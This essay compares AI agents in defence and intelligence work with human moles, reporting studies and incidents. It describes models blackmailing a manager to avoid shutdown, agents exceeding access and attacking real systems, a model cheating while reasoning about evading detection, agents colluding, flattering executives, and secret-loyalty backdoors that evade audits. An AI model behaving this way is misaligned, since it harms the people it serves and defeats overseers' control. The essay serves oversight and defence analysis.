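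The Pentagon has given far more people access to AI. Its GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The portal added two more models in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so the department does not depend on a single supplier. Staff can also use the portal to build agents that work with sensitive unclassified data. For classified networks, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May.

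A pilot programme announced in October would bring AI into one of the Pentagon's safeguards, the classification and declassification of documents (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* adds that the Air Force has 180 days to introduce a limited version. If it succeeds, it will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions.

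The present classification system works badly. Hundreds of officials make decisions with outdated software, errors are common, and about 140 million pages are waiting on paper. But classification helps determine who may read a document, so compartmentation depends on it. A consistent fault in the AI tool could expose secrets in many offices or hide information from people who need it.

On 12 October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described an "agent workforce" of AI systems that will help run and defend the Army's networks and attack those of opponents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human still oversees all of the agents' work. The command plans to give them more independence as they prove themselves. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection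 team of AI agents*, Eubank said that his staff treat each agent "just like a human operator" and that so far none has strayed.

Intelligence services promote people gradually, which is a sensible way to test their skills. It is a weaker test of trustworthiness, because Ames and Montes also built up records of acceptable work. Martin and Mercer warn that users may trust a model too much because it is nearly always right.

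### Misconduct in tests

The best-known evidence that models can misuse access is an experiment the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers put 16 leading models in charge of email accounts at fictional companies. According to The Decoder, the models could read sensitive company data and send messages without human approval. In one scenario, the model had no instructions to do anything malicious. It learned from the emails that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

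Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) gives the rates for five of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In other scenarios the models could leak secrets, and VentureBeat reports that some passed on confidential defence blueprints. In the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

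By Graves's account, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that one of its later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate "near zero". The company had found that training a model on examples of good conduct made little difference, while training it on the reasons for good conduct worked much better. This is progress on blackmail, but the scenario had been public for almost a year, so a low rate is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in situations that nobody has yet thought of.

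Anthropic (2026) tested at least 14 newer models from six developers that summer and still reported harmful behaviour in simulations. Its researchers were looking for such behaviour, so their findings show what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Whether the tests show intent

Critics object that these tests push a model towards a dramatic choice, and that researchers then describe the result as if the model were a scheming person. Summerfield and colleagues made this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human abilities in their animals. They called for better controls and a clearer statement of what would count as scheming.

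Martin and Mercer share some of this caution, although they believe the risk is real. They discuss a test in which a model made an illegal share trade on a confidential tip and then hid its reason from its manager. Its instructions had indicated that management disapproved of such trades. They argue that most people would take that as an order, but that the model may have kept pursuing its stated goal of making money. Apparent deceit can result from ambiguous instructions and patterns in the training data.

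Anthropic's own later explanation of the blackmail partly supports the critics. According to Graves, the models had learned from decades of fiction about computers that resist being switched off, and when a test resembled such a story, they continued it. If so, the blackmail rates were high partly because the scenario resembled a film.

Graves replies that "the scenario was engineered. The response was not." She also thinks the fiction explanation makes matters worse, because nobody knows what other stories in the training data might affect a model's analysis. Her first point is only half convincing, since an engineered scenario can largely produce the response. Her second is stronger, because an agency that received a distorted assessment would be no better off knowing that the model had been imitating fiction.

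There is also evidence from outside such stories. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agents took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so 8% is not a failure rate for products on sale.

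Anthropic cites a case outside testing in which the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that in June another agent, researching public spending on medicines, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal. It also reports that in July other agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

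These incidents show that models also misbehave outside fictional office scenarios. In most of them, an agent went too far in pursuing a task someone had given it, and none involved a model protecting itself from shutdown or secretly slanting intelligence. They are therefore good evidence that agents overreach, but much weaker evidence of deliberate betrayal like Philby's.

### A model can be copied and retested

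Graves points out that the comparison is imperfect because a model can be paused, copied and questioned in ways that no human officer can. An agency could give the same model thousands of invented cases, changing one detail at a time to see how the answers change. MI5 could not rerun Philby's handling of Volkov with a different man named in the letter.

Repetition is a large advantage, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model misuses its access in 1 out of 1,000 situations of a certain kind. The chance that 3,000 tests would all miss the fault is

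0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5%. Now suppose the model behaves well whenever a situation looks artificial, and that 90% of the tests look artificial. Only 300 tests can then reveal anything, and the chance of missing the fault becomes

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74,

or 74%. The agency could get back to 5% by running 30,000 tests. If the model recognised every test, no number of them would be enough.

Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests. Graves reports that Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview more often than it appeared in their written answers. Repeated testing is therefore most useful against faults that appear whether or not the model recognises a test. For other faults, it has the same weakness as the polygraph, which Ames passed twice.

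Copying also helps reviewers investigate a failure, when the notes and drafts of a human analyst like Montes may be gone. They can repeat an AI system's old analysis, look at what it left out, and remove a suspect report to see whether the conclusion changes. This strongly favours AI, but only if the agency has kept the version of the model, its instructions and the documents it read. But copies share the same faults, so having one check another is less useful.

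### Investigators can look inside a model

Until recently, auditors could see little more than a model's answers and its written reasoning. Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which translate some of a model's internal numerical activity into ordinary sentences. Graves describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. The translation showed the model working through ways to avoid detection, and she thinks reviewing only its output might not have revealed this.

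No service could look at Hanssen's thoughts this way. But the translation is partial, as Graves says, and investigators need another way to confirm what it shows. Anthropic was also examining its own product, so an outside agency would want to repeat the work before relying on it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a more direct test of inspection. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the hidden objective then investigated. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only question the model and read its replies, did not.

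The experiment made the task easier in one way, since the researchers had planted a single definite fault and the teams knew they were looking for something. Even so, the fourth team's result matters for governments, because an agency that rents access to a commercial model may be in much the same position. Graves notes that the developers can see into their models, while the agencies have the secret files and know what the model was used for. Inspection gives AI an advantage over a human insider to the extent that developers and agencies share what they have.

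Graves concludes that an agency that could have inspected a trusted system but did not will find that decision hard to defend. The FBI was in that position with Hanssen, because it had records of his searches for his own name for years before anyone read them.

### There may be no handler, and so no defector

Human spies usually reported to a foreign service whose own officers could expose them, as happened to Hanssen. A model whose faults come from training has no foreign handler, secret meetings or payments, so there is no file on it for a foreign officer to sell.

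In October 2026 the US National Security Agency and two civilian agencies published voluntary guidance on this kind of failure, which they call a control incident. According to Eurasia Review, the term covers significant actions by highly capable AI agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight without direction from an operator or adversary. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, counts ten recommended practices, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. The guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train and test advanced agents.

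Having no handler makes a model harder to expose, but it also limits the harm the model can do. Soviet sources died because the KGB acted on what Ames told it, and false reports reached Washington because Moscow knew which ones to send. A misaligned model with no foreign contact could still distort an assessment or leak a file, but it would not have an intelligence service to exploit the information it had access to.

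A hostile state might still direct an AI model, as a handler directs a human spy. Martin and Mercer describe how such a state could arrange for an organisation to buy a compromised system, or could slip hidden instructions into material that a sound system reads. They believe human insiders do the most harm when a capable foreign state directs them, and the same may be true of AI. A foreign service running such an operation would have officers and records, so a defector could expose it, as with human insiders.

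### Training faults and excess zeal

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the most dangerous insiders are those who have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. They seem loyal, pass their security checks and do useful work until an unusual situation reveals the difference between their goals and the organisation's. The paper uses the term "agentic insider threat" for models with the same trait.

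Angleton is the obvious human example. He did great harm without betraying anyone, but it is hard to rank him above Ames, whose victims were shot. The survey also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect such a model. This is true only because the survey defines the threat as a model that behaves correctly whenever anyone evaluates it. It gives no reason to think that most faulty models are that consistent, and Anthropic's simulations brought out harmful behaviour in many models.

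Zeal looks more common than disloyalty in the incidents so far. The agents in the British test went beyond their exercise while trying to solve it, and Eurasia Review notes that no outside hacker had to give them unauthorised instructions.

Such behaviour is easier to catch in one respect, because an agent that does not treat its actions as wrong has less reason to hide them. The maintainer whom the British test agent tried to pressure could see what was happening and refuse. But this difference is not reliable, because Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about detection when it cheated, although it had no foreign loyalty to protect.

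Some of the usual defences also do not work against zeal and training faults. Graves observes that models do not betray their users for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion, so an investigator cannot look for signs such as unexplained wealth. Vetters can examine a human candidate's debts and associates, but for a model Martin and Mercer suggest only loose equivalents, such as the quality of its training data. Deterrence is also more limited, since they apply it only to outsiders who might tamper with an AI system and not to the system itself.

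Analysis may become distorted without misconduct or visible error. Edmondson, a senior US naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems which reward speed and clear presentation can gradually make careful judgment harder to sustain. An AI model that always produced a tidy answer could have this effect on loyal analysts even if each answer was defensible, and counterintelligence officers would find no culprit.

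### How much a model can see and what it leaves on record

A model's access can exceed that of any human spy. Montes had to memorise a few papers at a time, but an agency deploys a model because the model can read everything. Martin and Mercer expect models to accumulate access over time, as employees do when they change jobs and keep their old permissions. A model might also persuade a manager that it cannot finish its work without more access.

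Restricting access to individual documents may not protect what they reveal together. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a model with access to separate, properly protected files on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. If someone asked which units would struggle over the next two months, the model could work out a military weakness that appeared in none of the files. A human analyst could do this too, but compartmentation usually prevents one person from reading all four files, so a faulty model is more dangerous.

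The same digital access can make a model easier to audit, since a computer system can log every file the model opens. That advantage disappears if the activity is logged under the wrong user. Help Net Security notes that agents often act with the permissions of the employee they work for. Unlike Hanssen's searches, which pointed to him, an agent's searches might therefore point to an innocent analyst.

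In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate recommends giving every agent its own identity and a record of its activities. He also says that organisations cannot shut down a compromised agent quickly enough, a problem his company is building a product to solve. The advice on identities is sound even if his company profits from it.

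It is much less clear how often AI agents cause insider incidents. Help Net Security reports a survey of 600 corporate security chiefs by Trellix, another vendor, in which 78% counted AI agents and machine identities as insiders. At companies that had suffered an incident, respondents attributed an average of 28% of incidents to AI or other autonomous systems, 29% to deliberate abuse by trusted people and 43% to carelessness by such people. The figures do not separate serious incidents from trivial ones, and they come from companies rather than intelligence services. They suggest that security staff already meet AI mistakes about as often as human malice, and human carelessness more often than either.

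## Relying on one AI model for many tasks

Over about ten years, Philby ran a counterintelligence section, then a station abroad, and then liaison with an ally. An AI model can do several jobs at once. A software company might use one model to write code, review it, watch other AI systems for misconduct and summarise the results for managers. If the model has a blind spot, it may make a mistake when writing the code and miss it in the other three jobs. This would be a common-mode failure within a single product.

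AI companies have gone furthest towards relying on one model for many tasks. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described leading models as already helping to develop their successors. By August, the company had results from a study in which copies of one model did most of the work.

### A study staffed by one model

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of training ten faults out of smaller models. The faults included deception, flattery and claims that a source did not support. For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the small model for about half an hour, and saw the score before trying again. Another copy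 of Opus 4.8 checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, did well on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison gives the agents an advantage. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company could reasonably give this work to a model even if people did it somewhat better.

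The study also had protections that did not depend on the agents' honesty. A separate program scored the results, and the operating system kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach. The code monitor was a weaker safeguard because it was the same model as the agents it checked. If it shared a blind spot with them, it could have approved a shortcut, although the hidden test would probably have shown that the method did not work elsewhere.

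Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, partly because an automated researcher is more dangerous where only fallible human judgment can catch its errors. Much of an intelligence agency's work can be checked only by such judgment. In 2002, for example, analysts could not check their conclusions about whether Iraq had mobile weapons plants against a known answer.

### Errors shared across companies

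An agency could try to avoid shared blind spots by having a different company's model check the work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different such models are by taking questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counting how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Test | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
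|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. An agency that bought the four best models on the market might therefore get less variety than one that bought four mediocre ones. Some of the overlap may come from misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key, which would produce agreement among independent experts too.

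Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated stronger models, because it could not recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong. Likewise, a model that reviews code or analysis is likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

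Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters make errors of equal size that lean neither way on average, and *r* is the correlation between them, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of the squared error:

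(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

Averaging the three models removes only 15% of the squared error, compared with 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

The human range comes from earlier research, and the questions may explain part of the difference, because even independent forecasters make the same mistake when an event surprises everyone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the finding about accuracy suggests that newer models would overlap at least as much.

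Models from different companies can also share a bias that nobody planted. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from different laboratories in 5,757 trials. The models reported to the chief executive of a fictional company and recommended whether to make investments. Their advice tended to favour the executive's personal interests, although nobody had told them to do this. This suggests that an official who consulted several models could mistake a shared tendency to please the boss for independent agreement, though the experiment does not show that models would tell an intelligence chief what he wanted to hear.

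### Traits passed through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on material that another has generated, which gives faults another way to spread. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, so a person checking the lists would have seen nothing else, and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on them. After this training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

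Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different internal settings, and they gave a mathematical reason. If the teacher and student start from the same settings, a small adjustment that makes the student's number lists more like the teacher's also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways.

Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that needs less computing power because it adds a small adjustable part to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and in the test. In one case, a student model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with matching instructions, but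 only to 12.9% when the test had none.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained a whole model, though a very small one. They also found it between models with different starting points. The table shows how often a student's preference rose above that of every student in a comparison group, and the median rise in those runs.

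| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting settings, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different settings and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Buying models from different developers therefore probably reduces this risk a great deal without removing it. Both groups studied simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or tree, so their results don't show how easily a more complicated fault would spread. The first row of the table is the most worrying for a company that builds each model partly with the previous one, because the company's teacher and student models may be closely related.

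### Agents that worked together

Related models can also cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise involving thousands of agents, which the company meant to keep apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

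METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that the agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. It suggested that this may have been because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But the agents also had other reasons to cooperate. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for the same way around them, and one researcher said that their training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. A second model was also involved, so the agents did not have to be identical copies to cooperate.

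Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. An agency that tests one copy of a model may therefore learn too little about how a hundred copies will behave together.

The three investigators of the OpenAI incident relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because they had only a few weeks to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. The copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR saw no specific case of the copies lying but could not rule it out.

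METR's investigators knew the weakness of their method, unlike the MI6 officers who accepted Philby's report on Volkov. They checked some of the work by hand and described the problem publicly. They thought they could not have finished the job in time without AI. Many institutions will probably come to rely on a model to investigate itself for the same reason.

### Secret loyalties

Nobody is known to have planted the shared errors and biases described so far. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* discusses a deliberate threat, a model that secretly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. His definition excludes models that go wrong by accident and models whose preferences are open. A secretly loyal model is the nearest AI equivalent of a recruited mole, because a hidden party benefits from what it does.

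Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models for testing narrow secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three small models to encourage harmful acts that would help one politician, but only in certain circumstances. The models otherwise behaved normally. Auditors then questioned them without access to their internal workings or training data.

When the auditors did not know whom the models served, their standard techniques detected nothing, even if they knew what would trigger the behaviour. Once they knew which politician it was, the most successful technique worked 17% of the time on one model, and most techniques did worse. Spy hunters have usually known which country a spy was working for. The investigators who found Ames were looking for a Soviet agent, and those who found Montes were looking for a Cuban one. An auditor of an AI model might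 have to consider every government, company and politician with a motive.

Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven samples that a monitoring model rated most worrying were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three samples rated most worrying was. These are few samples, but a single one could be enough to start an investigation. This check is much easier for a developer than for an agency that only rents the model. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data, citing subliminal learning as a reason for concern.

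Their models also showed the planted behaviour in only about 70% of the cases designed to bring it out, and less reliably in open-ended tests. Lamerton and Roger did not look inside the models, though doing so might have exposed the loyalty. Real attackers and real auditors could both do better than the researchers did.

Banerjee is especially worried that a model that did most of the work of building its successor could pass on a hidden loyalty without further help from the person who planted it. No human mole could do this; Philby could recommend a colleague, but he could not train every officer who joined MI6 after him. Banerjee expects an attacker to wait until models are capable enough to make the risk worthwhile. Each development job that a company gives its current model makes a hidden loyalty in that model more valuable to an attacker.

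### One model or four

Using several models is the obvious remedy for depending on one. Some invented numbers show when it helps. Suppose an agency has four models, each with an independent 2% chance of being misaligned. If all four review the same piece of code and harm occurs only when every one of them fails, the risk is

0.02⁴ = 0.00000016,

or 0.00016 in 1,000. But if each model can read every secret file and any one of them could leak the files, the risk is

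1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8%, nearly four times the risk from a single model.

The first result assumes that the four models' risks are independent, but shared training data makes them less independent. Suppose that 0.5 percentage points of each model's 2% risk come from a fault common to all four.

| Arrangement | Harm needs every model to fail | Any one failure causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 2% |
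| Four independent models | 0.000016% | 7.8% |
| Four models with a 0.5% chance of a common fault | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| One closely examined model | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With the common fault, the chance that all four reviewers fail is 1 in 200, about 31,000 times what it would be if they failed independently. Four reviewers are still better than one ordinary model, but only by a factor of four.

The last row covers the case in which the agency's experts can cut one model's risk to 0.5% by concentrating on it, but cannot improve any of the four if they divide their time. The one model is then far safer where a single failure is enough to cause harm. It is as safe as the four where harm requires all of them to fail, although that tie results from the figures chosen. For review work, one model is safer only if examination can reduce its risk below the chance of a fault shared by all four.

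An agency should not assume that closer examination will remove three-quarters of the risk, because even a model's developer can miss severe misalignment. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment so severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved.

Another advantage of using several models is that their answers can be compared. Banerjee points out that people who doubted one model could consult others from different organisations. Differing answers would not show which model was wrong, but they would give a human analyst a reason to investigate.

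An agency can also avoid much of the harm behind the 7.8% figure by dividing its files. If each of the four independent models can read only a different quarter of them, the chance of some leak is still 7.8%, and the average loss is still 2% of the files, as with one model. But the chance of losing everything falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 6 million. The CIA lost nearly all its best Soviet sources at once because of Ames, and a service could recover much more easily from losing a quarter of them. The best use of four models is therefore to have them check the same important work while keeping their access to secrets separate, and the worst is to give all four access to everything.

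### Checks the model does not run

An agency that relies on a model needs evidence that the model cannot alter, just as Ames could not alter the bank records used against him. It can keep the activity records where the model cannot access them, and have people read a sample of the original reports before seeing the model's summary.

The check is useful only if people stay good at this work. An analyst who has read only summaries for five years may not notice what a summary leaves out. People also cannot check everything, as METR found. They can concentrate on judgments where a mistake would do serious harm and check a random sample of the rest, so that the model cannot predict which work they will examine.

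### Records of the judgments it shaped

A developer can repair a faulty model but, as Graves points out, cannot recall an intelligence estimate or reopen a judgment that an agency has shared with an ally. If officials learned that a model had been distorting analysis for six months, they would need to know which products it had influenced and which decisions had relied on those products.

A label saying only that AI helped with a report would soon be useless, because it would appear on nearly every report. The label needs to show whether the model corrected the spelling, chose the sources or wrote the main judgment. It should also stay attached to the report, unlike the DIA's separate warning about the Iraqi National Congress defector.

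With such records, a damage assessment could establish whether the model's contribution had changed a conclusion, then trace the later work that depended on it and tell the readers. Reviewers could start with a sample. Suppose a model helped with 10,000 assessments, and people recheck 300 chosen at random and find no distortion. If 1% of the assessments were distorted, the chance of missing them all would be

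0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or 5%. The reviewers could be fairly confident that the true share was below 1%, but 1% of 10,000 is still 100 assessments. A model that distorted only a few judgments about one country could easily escape the sample, so reviewers would also have to recheck the most consequential work on each subject. They should not give that job to the suspect model or a close relative of it.

### Repeated examination

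Graves recommends re-examining models periodically, as agencies do with cleared officers. Pistillo and colleagues go further and want agencies to keep verifying that a model is reliable. They also want agencies to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. Deciding in advance would help when a popular model misbehaves, because managers who depend on it will be tempted to explain the behaviour away.

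Repeating the same test is not enough, as Ames's two polygraphs showed. A new examination is more useful if it takes account of something the last one didn't, such as a fault a developer has found elsewhere or a change in the model's training or duties. Anthropic added tests of this kind, although it had to learn what to look for from real incidents.

### Limiting the cost of suspicion

An agency can also become too suspicious. Angleton's colleagues counted both good and bad information against Nosenko, and an auditor who expects to find a disloyal model can make a similar mistake. Lamerton and Roger found that this could easily happen when an automated auditor knew exactly what loyalty to look for. They ran 20 audits on each of two versions of their smallest model. The version with a planted loyalty showed the loyal behaviour 40% of the time, while the original, which had none, gave answers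 that looked loyal 70% of the time. Without the original for comparison, an auditor could have judged an innocent model disloyal. Auditors can guard against this by asking other models the same questions and by deciding beforehand what result would clear the suspect model.

Suspending a model because of a false alarm harms no innocent person, whereas suspending Brian Kelley did. But if the same model writes the code, reviews it and drafts the analysis, suspending it stops all three. Managers would then have a strong reason to dismiss a warning, as CIA officers did when they kept distributing reports from agents they suspected Moscow controlled. An agency that kept some staff and a second model ready to take over the essential work could suspend its main model on a reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof.
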